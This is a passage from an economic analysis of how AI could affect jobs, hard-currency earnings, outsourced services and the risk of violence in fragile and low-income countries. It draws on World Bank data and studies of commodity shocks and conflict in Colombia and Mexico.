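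The World Bank measures adoption as the share of the whole population that uses ChatGPT. If AI spreads roughly as the internet did, that share would grow more than tenfold in low- and middle-income countries between 2025 and 2035, and the gap with rich countries would widen from 24 to 46 percentage points. If poorer countries catch up by 2055, their use would grow almost twentyfold by 2035. The World Bank concludes that adoption matters more than technical progress, which would raise exposure only fourfold even in the advanced scenario. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because adoption starts near zero and even a small increase is a large multiple.

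Technical progress also speeds up adoption. In 2022 a model as capable as the first ChatGPT needed 540 billion parameters, the internal numbers that store what a model has learned. By 2024 it needed only 3.8 billion, few enough to run on a phone without an internet connection.

### Informal work and farming as a cushion

Informal work protects poor economies because AI can do very little of it. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90 percent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves, so they have no employer who could dismiss them. Gmyrek and colleagues find that farming has minimal exposure to AI in countries at every income level.

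Farms and informal businesses can also take in people who lose formal jobs. In Indonesia, output fell by about 13 percent in 1998 during the Asian financial crisis, but the number of people in work did not fall. Many who had lost jobs in factories, offices and construction moved into farming and small-scale trade. Real wages, however, fell by roughly a third.

The COVID-19 pandemic showed that informal work does not always cushion a shock. Informal employment in Latin America had usually held up in recessions, but in 2020 it fell faster than formal employment in much of the region, because lockdowns kept street traders and casual labourers at home. They lost their earnings immediately, and few had insurance to replace the lost income.

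An AI shock would probably look more like Indonesia's crisis, since AI does not stop anyone from trading in the street. It would also be small compared with the informal economy. If informal workers already made up 82 percent of a country's workforce, the average for Africa, and another 3 percent lost office jobs and joined them, the informal workforce would grow by less than 4 percent. Earnings might fall noticeably in the capital, where most of the office jobs had been, but a collapse across the country is unlikely. The former office workers would lose much more. All of this could fail to show up in employment figures, because someone who loses a bank job and starts selling phone credit still counts as employed.

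### Who holds the exposed jobs

The small share of jobs at risk includes many of the best jobs in poor countries. In Senegal, 30 percent of workers in the richest fifth of households have jobs exposed to AI, compared with 6 percent in the poorest fifth. Among college graduates in low-income countries, 13.2 percent work in jobs at risk of automation, more than four times the share among all workers.

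The share of income lost could be much larger than the share of jobs lost. If 3 percent of workers earn four times the national average, they earn 12 percent of all wages. They may pay school fees for nieces and nephews, and they buy from the informal traders who seemed safe from AI. These workers also pay income tax, which hardly anyone in the informal economy does. The damage to public revenue would still be smaller than in a rich country, because poor countries rely more on sales taxes and customs duties.

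Some jobs exposed to AI may survive for political reasons. The World Bank finds that AI could automate or assist more tasks in public administration than in other sectors, especially in poorer countries. Governments often keep staff they do not need, to reward supporters or avoid protests. Many exposed workers therefore have an employer with little interest in replacing them.

AI could also prevent office jobs from being created in poor countries, which Gmyrek and colleagues call a "white-collar bypass". In today's rich countries, many women found their first paid job in clerical work and many young people started their careers there, but poor countries may never develop as much of it. Simulations by World Bank researchers suggest that the share of workers in high-skill services could stagnate or decline. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology provided only 2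 percent of jobs but 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019. If AI stopped such industries from expanding, the country would be much poorer than it might have been, but the harm would not show up in studies of displacement because few people would lose a job.

### Harm from AI used elsewhere

AI can harm a country that does not use it, and local exposure scores capture almost none of this harm. Foreign clients can replace the country's call-centre workers with AI, migrants can lose the wages they send home, and donors can cut aid if AI strains their own budgets. The World Bank also expects AI to favour countries with plenty of capital, and says AI data centres are already raising demand for electricity.

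Low exposure also protects a country less when other shocks arrive in the same year. Under the earlier formula for a country that amplifies shocks, a job shock of size 1 alone costs a poor country 1.5 percent of output. A rich country whose losses are proportional to the shock loses 3 percent from a job shock three times as large. But if the poor country also suffers an aid cut of size 3 that year, the same job shock adds a loss of 4.5 percent of output, more than the rich country loses.

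### The cost of slow adoption

Slow adoption delays AI's benefits as well as job losses, and Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that poor countries may feel the disruption before the gains. They estimate that 72 percent of the graduates in low-income countries whose jobs are at risk of automation already have internet access, while many workers whom AI could help do not. Only 4.3 percent of shop assistants in Guinea-Bissau are online, compared with nearly all in Poland.

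That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The surveys record whether people have internet access at home or in daily life, not whether their employers do. A bank with a good connection can replace a clerk who has no internet access, and a shop assistant may benefit from stock-control software that only the owner uses.

Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. It reports that 12 percent of jobs in Mali are exposed to AI and that only a tenth of the workers in those jobs are online, which is 1.2 percent of all workers. But it also reports that 22 percent of workers in Mali's richest fifth of households are online and in jobs that AI could assist. If that fifth of households contains about a fifth of all workers, these workers alone make up more than 4 percent of the workforce. Either way, few workers in Mali are in a position to gain from AI.

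At the Bangkok meeting, Georgieva said that lower exposure in poorer countries reflected slow adoption rather than greater protection, according to allAfrica's paraphrase. Taken literally, this confuses exposure with adoption. Exposure scores depend on what jobs people do, so a country where nobody used AI could still have a high score. But she is right that slow adoption is poor protection. The World Bank attributes about two-thirds of the gap in expected productivity gains between rich and poorer countries to lower adoption, and a third to lower exposure. A fragile state that is slow to adopt AI will keep some clerks in work for longer, but everyone else will miss most of the benefits AI could bring.

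## Outsourced work and growth through exports

Workers whose customers are abroad can lose their jobs to AI even if their own country is slow to adopt it. Outsourced work, meaning services sold remotely to foreign clients, is therefore where AI can most directly displace jobs in a poor country. It includes call centres, back-office work, freelancing and data labelling.

Few fragile states sell enough outsourced work for its loss to disrupt the whole economy. But AI could make it harder for many more of them to grow rich, by making cheap labour worth much less. Most of the poor countries that have grown rich since 1950 did so partly by selling cheap labour to richer buyers.

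### What outsourced work pays for

Foreign clients usually pay outsourcing firms in dollars or euros. The firms change most of this money into local currency to pay their staff, and banks sell the dollars and euros to importers, who need them to buy fuel, medicine and machinery. A poor country's government cannot print hard currency (money that foreign sellers readily accept), so a country that runs short has to borrow, let its own currency lose value or import less.

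Most outsourced jobs go to young people with some education, who often have little other chance of formal work. The World Bank's latest *World Development Report* puts youth unemployment at more than 25 percent in some Middle Eastern and North African countries, and finds it concentrated among the educated.

An invented country shows how the loss of these jobs would spread. It has 20 million people, 8 million workers, $5 billion in exports and $3.6 billion in tax revenue. Foreign clients cancel contracts that supported 20,000 jobs. They had been paying $12,000 a year for each job. Of that, $6,000 went to the worker, $2,000 went back abroad for software and equipment, and $4,000 covered local costs and profit. The government took 15 percent of each worker's pay in income tax, 10 percent of the remaining pay in sales tax, and 10 percent of the $4,000 in local costs and profit. Each worker supported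 four relatives.

| Yearly loss | Amount | Compared with the whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 20,000 | 0.25% of workers |
| Pay | $120 million | Supported 0.5% of the population |
| Hard currency, after imported software and equipment | $200 million | 4% of export earnings |
| Tax | $36 million | 1% of revenue |

The country loses 16 times as large a share of its hard currency as of its jobs. The currency is also harder to recover. If all 20,000 workers find informal work at $2,000 a year, their families get back a third of the lost pay and the government gets back a little sales tax, but the new work brings in no dollars. The families will buy fewer imported goods, which offsets part of the lost currency.

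In a good year the country could manage this. If its reserves were already low, the missing $200 million could help push down the currency. Imported food and fuel would then cost more for everyone, including farmers with no connection to the call centres, which would amplify a shock that began with a small group in the capital.

### Which fragile states depend on it

Fragile states vary widely in how much they depend on outsourced work, from heavily to almost not at all. India and the Philippines are poor guides to these states, though they dominate discussions of outsourcing because their industries are so large.

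Ukraine is the clearest case of heavy dependence. Computer services made up 41.4 percent of its services exports in the first half of 2026, according to Lviv IT Cluster's *Ukraine's IT Service Export Remains Resilient* (2026), and about 12 percent of all exports, including goods, according to The Odessa Journal. A study reported by Interfax-Ukraine found that the industry produced 3.2 percent of the country's output in 2025 and paid 50.5 billion hryvnias (roughly $1.2 billion) in tax. It also estimates that each IT specialist supports 2.29 jobs elsewhere in the economy. Ukraine would probably lose fewer than that for each IT job lost, because many of those workers would find other customers.

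Ukraine is highly exposed to this shock because much of the outsourced work it sells is programming, which AI agents now do well. But its fragility may be low, since its record during the war suggests that it can cope better than most states on the World Bank's last combined list.

Pakistan, which is on the OECD's list, earned $4.6 billion from IT exports in the year to June 2026. Farooqi (2026), in *IT exports hit record $4.6b*, calculates that this was almost 46 percent of services exports. Figures in the State Bank of Pakistan's *The State of Pakistan's Economy* imply that IT made up only about 9 percent of all exports the previous year. That same year, Pakistanis working abroad sent home $38.3 billion, ten times what the IT industry earned. A 10 percent fall in these remittances would cost Pakistan as much hard currency as losing the entire IT industry.

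The Palestinian territories have a smaller technology industry that matters more than its size suggests, because Israeli restrictions make it hard to export much else. It contributes about 5 percent of output, GDN Online reports, and much of that comes from outsourcing and consulting. But the West Bank depends far more on jobs in Israel. The World Bank's *Palestinian Economic Monitor* (2026) attributes the West Bank's growth of about 3 percent in 2025 partly to the return of some of those jobs.

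Outsourcing in Nigeria is still mostly an ambition. The government wants to create a million jobs tied directly to service exports within five years, according to Nairametrics' *Nigeria relaunches National Talent Export Programme* (2025). Yet Intelpoint's *Financial services dominated Nigeria's $1.5bn digital services exports in 2024* shows negligible exports of computer services. Official data probably miss some freelancers whose foreign clients pay them through online wallets, but crude oil and remittances bring in far more. *Developing a digital trade strategy in Nigeria* (Agarwal, Mba-Kalu and colleagues, 2025) lists reliable electricity and fast internet among the things the industry still needs. Nigeria therefore has few outsourcing jobs to lose to AI, but AI could prevent it from creating many of the jobs it hopes for.

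Lebanon and Ethiopia resemble Nigeria more than Ukraine. Lebanon has skilled programmers, but its economy depends largely on money from its diaspora. Ethiopia earns most of its hard currency from coffee, gold, its state airline and remittances. In the poorest fragile states, such as Somalia and South Sudan, outsourced work is too small to have much effect on the national accounts.

### Hiring in South Asia

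The best evidence of displacement in outsourced work comes from South Asia. The World Bank's *South Asia Development Update* (2025) uses online job listings to compare occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT. The data cover 28 million listings between 2020 and March 2025, according to the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?*

The widely quoted fall of about 20 percent in listings for the most exposed and replaceable jobs is relative to other occupations (World Bank, 2025). Listings for these jobs still grew by 41 percent on average, while listings for the least exposed jobs grew by 96 percent. Employers were adding the most exposed jobs more slowly, which is bad news for people leaving school but very different from mass dismissal.

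Demand for call-centre agents fell more than average, dropping 24 percent relative to demand for machine operators, whose work AI can do little of. The wider business services sector includes the back-office and software work that South Asian firms do for foreign clients. Job listings in that sector grew 35 percent more slowly than in other sectors after ChatGPT's release, and wages fell 8 percent relative to wages elsewhere.

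The losses fell on junior office workers with less education. Listings for jobs that required only secondary schooling fell by 24 percent in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Listings for university graduates and senior posts showed no such change. An industry can hire fewer beginners while keeping its current staff for years, so the damage appears first among young people who have never had a job.

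AI may not be the only cause. Technology companies around the world cut back hiring in late 2022 and 2023, after interest rates rose, and this would have reduced demand for Indian programmers even without ChatGPT. Comparing programmers with electricians or machine operators cannot separate the two causes. The hiring slump explains less of the fall in demand for call-centre agents and proofreaders, who work for many other industries.

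Firms with foreign owners or customers cut back the most, perhaps because multinationals, unlike local firms, can easily move an automated task to another country. The World Bank examined job listings from 196,202 South Asian firms and found that, after ChatGPT's release, postings fell by 1.6 percent more in firms with fairly high exposure to AI than in those with fairly low exposure. The estimate is much smaller than 20 percent, probably because it covers all hiring, not only hiring of the most replaceable staff.

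Exports are more encouraging. India's sales of technology services kept growing quickly while hiring slowed, which suggests that its firms are using AI to do more work with fewer new staff. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that an AI assistant raised the output of customer-support agents by 15 percent, which means a firm with a fixed number of calls would need about 13 percent fewer agents. If the firm keeps its clients, the country still earns the hard currency and some of the tax, and most of the loss falls on people who would otherwise have been hired.

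It is uncertain whether fragile states can repeat this. The great majority of the listings are Indian, the country comparison leaves out Pakistan, and the data don't cover freelancing. India's outsourcing firms are large and experienced, so they can redesign a service around AI and offer the client a lower price. A small firm in Gaza with an unreliable internet connection is more likely to lose the client.

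### Exports and freelancing in 2026

The newest figures from fragile states show no collapse in outsourced work. The IT Ukraine Association's *Ukraine's IT exports grew by 4.1% in H1 2026* (2026) reports that the country's exports of computer services rose to $3.34 billion in the first half of 2026, up 4.1 percent. Sales grew by 8.7 percent to the United States but fell by 14.6 percent to Germany. Monthly export earnings were still about 9 percent below the 2022 average. The war has driven away workers and clients, so it is impossible to tell from these totals how much AI has contributed to the shortfall.

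Pakistan's IT exports grew by 21 percent in the year to June 2026. Nukta's *Pakistani freelancers earn record $1.76 billion in FY26* reports that freelancers' earnings rose by 78 percent over the same period. Growth this large would be very surprising if AI were already destroying overall demand for Pakistani freelancers.

However, some of the growth may not be new work. The News' *Freelance IT export earnings hit $959m in July-April* (2026) quotes an explanation that credits the increase mainly to central bank measures, such as making it easier for freelancers to open accounts. A designer who switches from an informal payment channel to a bank adds to recorded exports without earning more. Totals can also rise while many individuals lose out, for example if programmers who use AI win larger contracts and translators find no work. Nobody has published the figures by occupation that would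 show whether this is happening.

### Data labelling moves easily

Data labelling is one of the few kinds of outsourced work that AI created. Workers prepare the examples from which AI models learn, for instance by marking pedestrians in videos or ranking a chatbot's answers. Because they need little more than a computer and an internet connection, a company can move the work to another country within days.

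After 2022, Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, moved projects from the Philippines to Kenya, Nigeria and Venezuela in search of cheaper workers, according to the economics blog Under Development. In the Philippine city of Cagayan de Oro, pay per task halved, and on some projects it fell from $10 to less than a cent. In March 2024, the company cut off workers in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan, Gold reports, citing an investigation by the news site Rest of World.

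Kenyan workers told the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project that publishes workers' testimony, that they lost access to both future work and money they had already earned. The company told CBS News that it had paid for all work that followed its guidelines. Either way, the workers had no notice period, severance pay or practical way to appeal.

Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, employed its workers formally and gave them more warning. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026) reports that the company gave redundancy notices to 1,108 of them in April 2026, after Meta, the owner of Facebook, ended a major contract. Sama had already stopped moderating content for Meta after former moderators sued both companies over pay and mental health support, according to AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). The data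 labelling work that remained still depended heavily on Meta.

None of this is strictly displacement, because a company that moves or cancels work has not necessarily given it to AI. But demand is also shifting away from simple tasks that anyone can learn. In September 2025, xAI dismissed about 500 general labellers and set out to hire specialists. Doctors, lawyers and scientists can still provide useful training data, but rich countries have far more of these specialists. Data labelling can give a few thousand people in Nairobi or Lagos a useful income for some years, but it is not a sound basis for a government's growth plan.

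### The argument about growth

Even a fragile state that sells no outsourced work has a stake in what happens to it, because it might have sold some later. The long-run argument has three premises:

1. Poor countries have grown rich mainly by selling cheap labour to richer buyers.
2. AI and robots will remove the advantage of cheap labour.
3. No other activity employs so many people while also making them more productive.

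If all three are true, AI will leave today's poor countries without the best-tested way to become rich. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) expects companies to bring remote office work home first and factory work later, as AI makes robots more capable. It draws on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argue that automation could also worsen poor countries' terms of trade, so their exports would buy fewer imports. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* warns of "premature deprofessionalization", much the same idea as the white-collar bypass.

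The first premise fits East Asia well. South Korea, Taiwan and China began by exporting simple goods such as clothes and toys, then moved on to steel, ships and electronics. Export earnings paid for machinery, factories hired millions of people from farms, and firms learned by meeting the demands of foreign customers. Besides cheap labour, this growth required governments that could keep order, run ports and schools, and withdraw support from firms that failed to export. Many fragile states have had equally low wages for decades without attracting many factories.

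The second premise depends on the cost of doing the work without people. If an hour-long task costs a company $25 at home and $5 abroad, the company saves $20 by sending it abroad. But if AI can do the task equally well for $1, even cutting the foreign worker's wage to $4 would not win the work back. The advantage of low wages survives only in tasks where AI is worse or more expensive than a person who earns $5 an hour.

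### Evidence from African internet cables and Mexican factories

Two studies of earlier technologies help test these premises. In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019), the economists Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen studied how employment changed when undersea internet cables reached the African coast around 2010. Across 12 countries, they compared places already connected to their country's network of land cables, which got much faster internet, with places off the network, which did not.

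The employment rate rose by between 4.6 and 13.2 percent in connected places, depending on the survey. Both graduates and less educated workers gained, and the jobs did not seem to have moved from nearby towns. Data on firms, available for only some of the countries, suggested that more businesses opened and existing ones exported more. These findings support the first premise by suggesting that better access to customers can create many jobs even where institutions are weak.

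In a 2024 comment, the economist David Roodman reanalysed the data behind this result and found that most of the gains did not hold up when he corrected the survey locations and changed the somewhat arbitrary distance used to define a connected place. Fast internet may still have created jobs, but the size of the effect is now very uncertain. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because AI can replace workers as well as connect them with distant customers as a cable does.

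The second study, *Robots and Reshoring* (2020) by the economist Marius Faber, examines replacement in local labour markets in Mexico between 1990 and 2015. Employment and exports did worse in areas that made goods American factories were starting to make with robots than in other areas. This is the mechanism in the second premise, and it operated even though Mexican workers earned a fraction of American wages.

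Other research makes the overall effect less clear. *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (2019), by Erhan Artuc, Luc Christiaensen and Hernan Winkler, also found that American robots reduced Mexican exports, but found no overall fall in wage employment between 2004 and 2014. Gains elsewhere roughly offset losses in areas with easily automated jobs. *Robots, Tasks, and Trade*, by Artuc and two other colleagues, found that industries in rich countries bought more from poorer countries after adopting robots, because they expanded and needed more parts and materials.

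Robots can destroy jobs in particular places without reducing trade as a whole. AI could be worse for exporters of services, because a company that automates its customer calls does not need more foreign parts, as a manufacturer that adds robots might. The evidence that automation can replace outsourced work is good for routine services, where hiring has already slowed. It is much weaker for manufacturing, where robots still struggle with many low-paid, fiddly tasks, such as sewing a shirt.

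### Can anything replace it?

The third premise is the hardest to establish because it covers everything else a country could do. *Under Development* assesses whether several alternatives earn hard currency, employ many people and make workers steadily more productive, and concludes that none does all three.

| Alternative | Earns hard currency? | Employs many people? | Raises productivity? |
|---|---|---|---|
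| Farm exports | Yes | On farms, but not in processing | Yes, but farms then need fewer workers |
| Tourism | Yes, though much of it leaves again | In safe places with attractions | Slowly |
| Data centres | Mostly saves it | No | Indirectly |
| Energy | If foreign buyers commit | No | In the industries that use it |
| Minerals | Yes | Few, even with processing | In processing |
| Labour migration | Yes | As many as other countries admit | Mostly abroad |

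Farm exports look more promising for fragile states than the blog suggests. Kenya's cut-flower industry earns more than $800 million a year and employs well over 100,000 people. The blog is right that, for the world as a whole, demand for food is limited and farms shed workers as they become more productive. But one small country can export far more without flooding the market. Madagascar grows about 100,000 tons of lychees a year and exports only a fifth. A planned factory there to freeze-dry fruit would employ only hundreds of people, but it could raise the incomes of the farmers who supply it. This would not bring growth like South Korea's, but it would leave many poor households better off.

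Tourism brought Africa $42.6 billion in 2024, or 41 percent of its services exports. Hotels need many staff, and rich people will probably travel more if AI makes them richer. But hotels often belong to foreign companies and import their food, and in small island economies more than half of each tourist's spending can leave the country. Productivity also grows slowly, because guests are paying partly for attentive service. The worst problem for fragile states is that few tourists will visit a country at war.

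Data centres offer land-rich countries a share of the AI boom, but a very large one employs only 100 to 200 people. The smaller centres that African countries could host could still save hard currency, although the blog discounts them because they mostly serve local customers. Nigeria spends an estimated $850 million a year on foreign cloud services, and each dollar it no longer spent abroad would be worth as much as a dollar of exports. But the centres would have to import their chips, and they need reliable power. Spare electricity can run out quickly. Ethiopia earned about $220 million in its best year by selling hydropower to bitcoin miners, but its own demand grew, and within three years it was winding the contracts down.

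Energy exports depend on buyers who may change their minds. The German utility RWE was to be the main customer of a $10 billion project in Namibia to make fuel from wind and solar power, but it withdrew without signing a binding contract. Using the power at home to process minerals avoids this problem. A plant in Namibia now makes iron this way, with a workforce in the dozens.

Mineral processing can bring in a lot of money. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel in 2020, which forced companies to build smelters there, and its exports of processed nickel have since grown several times over. Few fragile states have a large enough share of the world's supply of any mineral to copy this, and smelters employ far fewer people than clothing factories.

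### Sending workers abroad

Labour migration earns the most. Migrants sent about $654 billion to poorer countries in 2024, more than those countries received in either foreign investment or aid. Remittances are also steady. When the pandemic began, foreign investment in poorer countries other than China fell by more than 30 percent, while recorded remittances fell by only 1.6 percent. Remittances go directly to families, so a weak government can't waste them or easily steal them.

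Migration can raise a poor person's income far more than any aid programme does. Economists Michael Clemens, Claudio Montenegro and Lant Pritchett compared workers of the same age, sex and schooling inside and outside the United States. They conservatively estimated that a worker from the median country in their sample earned about four times as much in the United States as at home, and a worker from Yemen more than 16 times as much.

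AI may make labour migration more valuable for a while. Many migrants care for the elderly, clean or build, and machines do this work badly. Richer and older populations will want more of it. But if AI pushes office workers in rich countries out of their jobs, some will compete for care work, and voters may become less willing to admit foreigners.

Politics is already the tightest limit on working abroad. Britain opened a visa route for care workers in 2022, and employers recruited more than 220,000 people from abroad. In mid-2025 the government closed the route to new applicants overseas, although the industry still had over 100,000 vacancies. In June 2025 the United States barred most Yemenis from entering, even though few people would gain more from working there. The West Bank depends heavily on jobs that require Israel's permission, and its economy shrank sharply after Israel withdrew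 most Palestinian work permits in October 2023.

Remittances have contributed only modestly to growth in the countries that receive them. The Philippines has sent workers abroad under a national programme since 1974 and now receives about $40 billion a year from them, but it has not industrialised as its East Asian neighbours did. Families spend most of the money on daily needs and housing. Large inflows can also raise the value of the currency, which makes a country's other exports more expensive. The Philippines still built an outsourcing industry that earns roughly as much as remittances do, so sending workers abroad evidently does not prevent other exports from growing.

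The blog's three tests are useful but stricter than necessary, because a country does not need a single activity that passes all of them. It can earn hard currency from remittances and mining, and create jobs in farming and construction. This mixture would probably bring slower growth because it lacks the learning that East Asian factories provided, but even slow growth would be a great improvement for a country where income per person has been falling.

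### Replies to the argument

Some economists expect AI to open more export markets than it closes. The World Bank reports that the World Trade Organization forecasts AI could raise global trade by 34 to 37 percent by 2040, partly by reducing language barriers and the cost of customs paperwork. With AI translation, a French-speaking engineer in Kinshasa could work for a client who speaks only English. Translation would help French- and Arabic-speaking countries most, since they have had little share in the English-language call-centre trade.

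This reply is weaker for routine services. Software that can translate a customer's complaint well enough for a foreign agent to resolve it can probably resolve the complaint without the agent. Translation helps most where clients still want a person, for example to inspect a site, take responsibility for a design or understand a local market.

Buyers made richer by AI would probably also import more, but much of the extra money would go to exporters of minerals, holidays and luxury goods. Coffee exporters would gain less, because people do not drink twice as much coffee when their income doubles. A country such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines cobalt and copper, could sell much more without creating many jobs.

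The most persuasive reply is that many fragile states had little chance of growing through exports, even without AI. Suppose wages make up a fifth of a clothing factory's costs in an ordinary developing country. Moving to a country where wages are half as high would cut its costs by a tenth. If the factory then has to run on diesel generators, hire guards and wait weeks for a container to clear the port, the saving disappears. In countries such as Somalia and South Sudan, obstacles like these have kept factories away for decades.

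Ethiopia had a better chance of growing through exports, having built industrial parks and attracted foreign clothing companies. But in January 2022 the United States ended its duty-free access because of human rights abuses during the war in Tigray, and some of the companies left. The war and the loss of duty-free access have damaged Ethiopia's clothing industry more than robots have.

The reply fails for Bangladesh, which is on the OECD's list of fragile states and has already grown a great deal through exports. Its clothing factories employ about four million people and produce more than four-fifths of its goods exports. Chatbots pose little threat to these factories, but a robot that could sew cheaply would be a disaster, because Bangladesh has no other industry that could employ as many workers or earn as much hard currency.

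## When lost income leads to violence

Job losses in an industry as large as Bangladesh's clothing factories would cause great hardship, but hardship often doesn't lead to violence. Economists who study civil war have found that some losses of income increase fighting, some reduce it, and many have no detectable effect. The outcome depends largely on who loses income and whether an armed group is there to recruit them.

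### Wages, prizes and state revenue

Economists have three main explanations for why income affects fighting:

- **Opportunity cost:** People who fight give up the wages they could have earned, so lower wages make recruits cheaper.
- **Rapacity:** Fighting becomes more worthwhile when there is more wealth to seize, such as oil revenue.
- **State revenue:** A government that loses income has less money to pay soldiers or buy off potential rebels.

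A simple inequality combines all three. A person joins an armed group if

p × V > w + c

where p is the chance that fighting pays off, V is the person's share of the winnings, w is the wage forgone, and c is the risk of death or prison, expressed in money. Suppose a young man in an invented country earns $1,000 a year picking coffee. The country also exports oil, which pays for its army.

| What changes | Expected gain (p × V) | Wage plus risk (w + c) | Does he join? |
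|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% of $5,000 = $1,500 | $1,000 + $700 = $1,700 | No |
| Coffee price falls | 30% of $5,000 = $1,500 | $700 + $700 = $1,400 | Yes |
| Oil price rises | 30% of $6,000 = $1,800 | $1,000 + $700 = $1,700 | Yes |
| Oil price falls, army still paid | 30% of $4,000 = $1,200 | $1,000 + $700 = $1,700 | No |
| Oil price falls, army unpaid | 40% of $4,000 = $1,600 | $1,000 + $500 = $1,500 | Yes |

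A fall in the oil price discourages rebellion by making the government less worth capturing. But if the government stops paying its army, rebels face less risk and have a better chance of winning. The same shock can therefore discourage or encourage rebellion, and only evidence can show which effect is larger in a given country.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

The best-known evidence comes from Colombia, where left-wing guerrillas fought the government and right-wing paramilitaries for decades. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2013) studied attacks, clashes and deaths in more than 950 municipalities between 1988 and 2005. A fall in the world coffee price hurts municipalities with many coffee farms and hardly affects those with none, so if violence then rises more in the coffee municipalities, the price is a likely cause.

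Coffee prices fell by 68 percent between 1997 and 2003. The fall led to 18 percent more guerrilla attacks, 31 percent more paramilitary attacks and 14 percent more deaths in municipalities that grew coffee than in those that did not. Wages and working hours also fell more in coffee areas, as the opportunity cost argument predicts. Satellite images showed no sign that coffee areas had switched to growing coca, so the drug trade does not explain the result.

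Oil had the opposite effect. When its price rose by 137 percent between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks increased by 14 percent more in oil-producing municipalities than in others. Local governments there received more oil revenue, and armed groups kidnapped more politicians and community leaders. Paramilitaries also stole oil by drilling many holes in the main pipeline. As with oil, higher prices for coal and gold increased violence, while higher prices for sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco reduced it.

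The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. In an early draft, Dube and Vargas (2008) estimated that the same fall in coffee prices increased the four measures of violence by only 4 to 8 percent.

The draft also contains a model that explains why coffee and oil differ. Coffee needs many workers, so a higher price raises wages. Oil needs mostly machinery, so a higher price creates wealth to steal without creating many jobs. In the model, people take up violent theft until it pays no better than legal work, which happens when

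S / n = w / Y

where S is the share of the country's income that n fighters steal, w is the wage, and Y is what the country would earn if everyone worked legally. Each extra fighter adds less to the loot than the one before, so S / n falls as more people fight. If every income in the country halved, w / Y would stay the same and so would the number of fighters. Violence increases only if wages fall relative to the income that fighters can steal.

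### Do price shocks start wars?

Colombia was already at war when coffee prices fell. Starting a war takes leaders, weapons and organisation as well as willing recruits, so evidence that low prices worsen a war does not show that they cause new ones.

In *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, Bazzi and Blattman (2014) found no evidence across countries that lost income leads to violence, even after large shocks in high-risk countries. They measured how the prices of 65 commodities changed between 1957 and 2007 and weighted each country's shock by how much of its economy depended on those exports. Higher prices did seem to make existing wars somewhat shorter and less deadly. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Conflict*, a set of slides on the study, Bazzi (2014) reports that results were no different for countries that were especially poor, unequal or ethnically polarised. He also warns that failing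 to find an effect does not prove that there is none.

The warning was justified. *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone, 2025) reanalysed Bazzi and Blattman's data on 118 countries and found that a fairly large rise in farm prices (one standard deviation) cut the risk of a new civil war by about 30 percent. The two studies differ mainly in how they weight commodities. Bazzi and Blattman updated each country's weights as its exports changed, while Ciccone held them fixed.

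Updating the weights can hide the effect, even though it seems more accurate. Suppose unrest in a country that exports coffee and copper disrupts the coffee harvest for several years before a war. Coffee's weight in the index shrinks, so a later fall in its price barely changes the index, even if that fall helped cause the war. Fixed weights avoid this problem, though they can become outdated over 50 years. Ciccone's method is probably better for this question, and with it the evidence on new wars agrees with most of the evidence on existing ones.

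The effect is still small in absolute terms. If a country has a 2 percent chance of civil war in a given year, a price fall of that size would raise that chance to about 2.6 percent. Almost all countries that suffer such a shock will get through the year without a new civil war.

*Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2020) combined 46 natural experiments, most of them comparisons like the one in Colombia. On average, price changes had no effect on conflict, because effects in opposite directions cancelled out. Higher farm prices reduced conflict, while higher prices for oil and for minerals that people can dig up by hand, such as some diamonds and gold, increased it. The farm result varied a lot between studies, so it is less certain to hold elsewhere. In one study, higher banana prices made conflict worse only in areas with large plantations, which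 employ fewer people per dollar of output than small farms.

State revenue is the hardest of the three explanations to test. Higher export prices may shorten wars because governments can afford better armies, or because rebels leave to take better jobs. Bazzi points out that these effects are difficult to separate because a price rise usually brings both.

### Factory jobs and drug gangs in Mexico

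Farm prices are a poor guide to AI, which will mostly replace workers in towns. Job losses in Mexican factories are a closer parallel. Chinese exports to the United States were taking customers from these factories, and some towns suffered more than others because they happened to make the same goods as China. *The Violent Consequences of Trade-Induced Worker Displacement in Mexico* (Dell, Feigenberg and Teshima, 2018) uses this difference to estimate how job losses affected violence in 520 urban municipalities.

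Between 2007 and 2010, losing factory jobs equal to about 5 percent of its non-farm workforce raised a municipality's drug-related murder rate by an estimated 5.4 per 100,000 people, though the true effect could be close to zero or twice as large. The average rate rose by 15 over the same period. The estimated effect was about 12 when the lost jobs had belonged to young men with little schooling, who fill the lowest ranks of the drug trade.

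The effect also depended on whether gangs were already present. A job loss of the same size raised the murder rate by about 30 per 100,000 where a major trafficking organisation operated, but had no effect in the 144 municipalities with no drug trade at the start.

Dell and colleagues suggest that gangs hired the unemployed as lookouts, who need to know the area and so are hard to bring in from elsewhere. Cheaper lookouts made a trafficking route more profitable, which gave rival gangs more reason to fight over it. Low wages also meant that people gave up less by turning to crime. Cocaine seizures rose in the places that lost jobs, which supports this account. Those places had also not been growing unusually violent over the previous 15 years.

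Trade can increase violence without any job losses. Marginal Revolution's *The downside of NAFTA?* (2026) quotes a study of the 1994 agreement that opened trade between Mexico, the United States and Canada. Drug-related murders on likely trafficking routes rose by 2.1 per 100,000, or 26 percent of the earlier average. Changes in wages could not explain the increase. Violence apparently rose because smuggling became more profitable, just as higher oil prices attracted violence in Colombia.

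### A trial with former fighters in Liberia

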